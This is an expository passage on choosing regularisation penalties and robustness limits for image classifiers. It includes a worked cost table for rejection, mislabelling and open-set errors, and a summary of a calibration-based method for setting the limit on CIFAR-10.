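Suppose rejecting an input from a known class counts as 1 unit of harm, and misclassifying such an input or accepting an unfamiliar one counts as 5. Three networks, each at its best threshold, give these results on 1,000 inputs from known classes and 200 unfamiliar inputs.

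| λ | Members refused | Members mislabelled | Strangers admitted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 410 |
| 0.005 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 60 | 20 | 600 |

The middle penalty is best here. If unfamiliar inputs were a tenth as common and the thresholds stayed the same, the totals would be 185, 217.5 and 510, and the weakest penalty would be best.

Some studies use a simpler rule and leave unstated what it assumes about how often inputs are attacked. *Robust Alignment*, for example, ranks methods by the average of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. This average equals overall accuracy when half of all inputs are attacked, a far higher share than most systems would face.

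Chiron and colleagues propose choosing the limit L by calibration. After each pass through the data, they find the softmax temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divide L by it. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, with 86.6% accuracy, 43.3% accuracy under attack and a calibration error of 0.008. The method avoids a search over many values of L, but it doesn't account for how much harm each error does. It also uses only familiar images, so the chosen limit may not suit a system that encounters many unfamiliar ones.

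Their results also suggest that the best strength of regularisation depends on the amount of data. With 50,000 training images, L settled at about 35, but with 1,000 it settled at 5.2, a much tighter limit. A λ chosen on a small pilot dataset may therefore be too strong for the full dataset.
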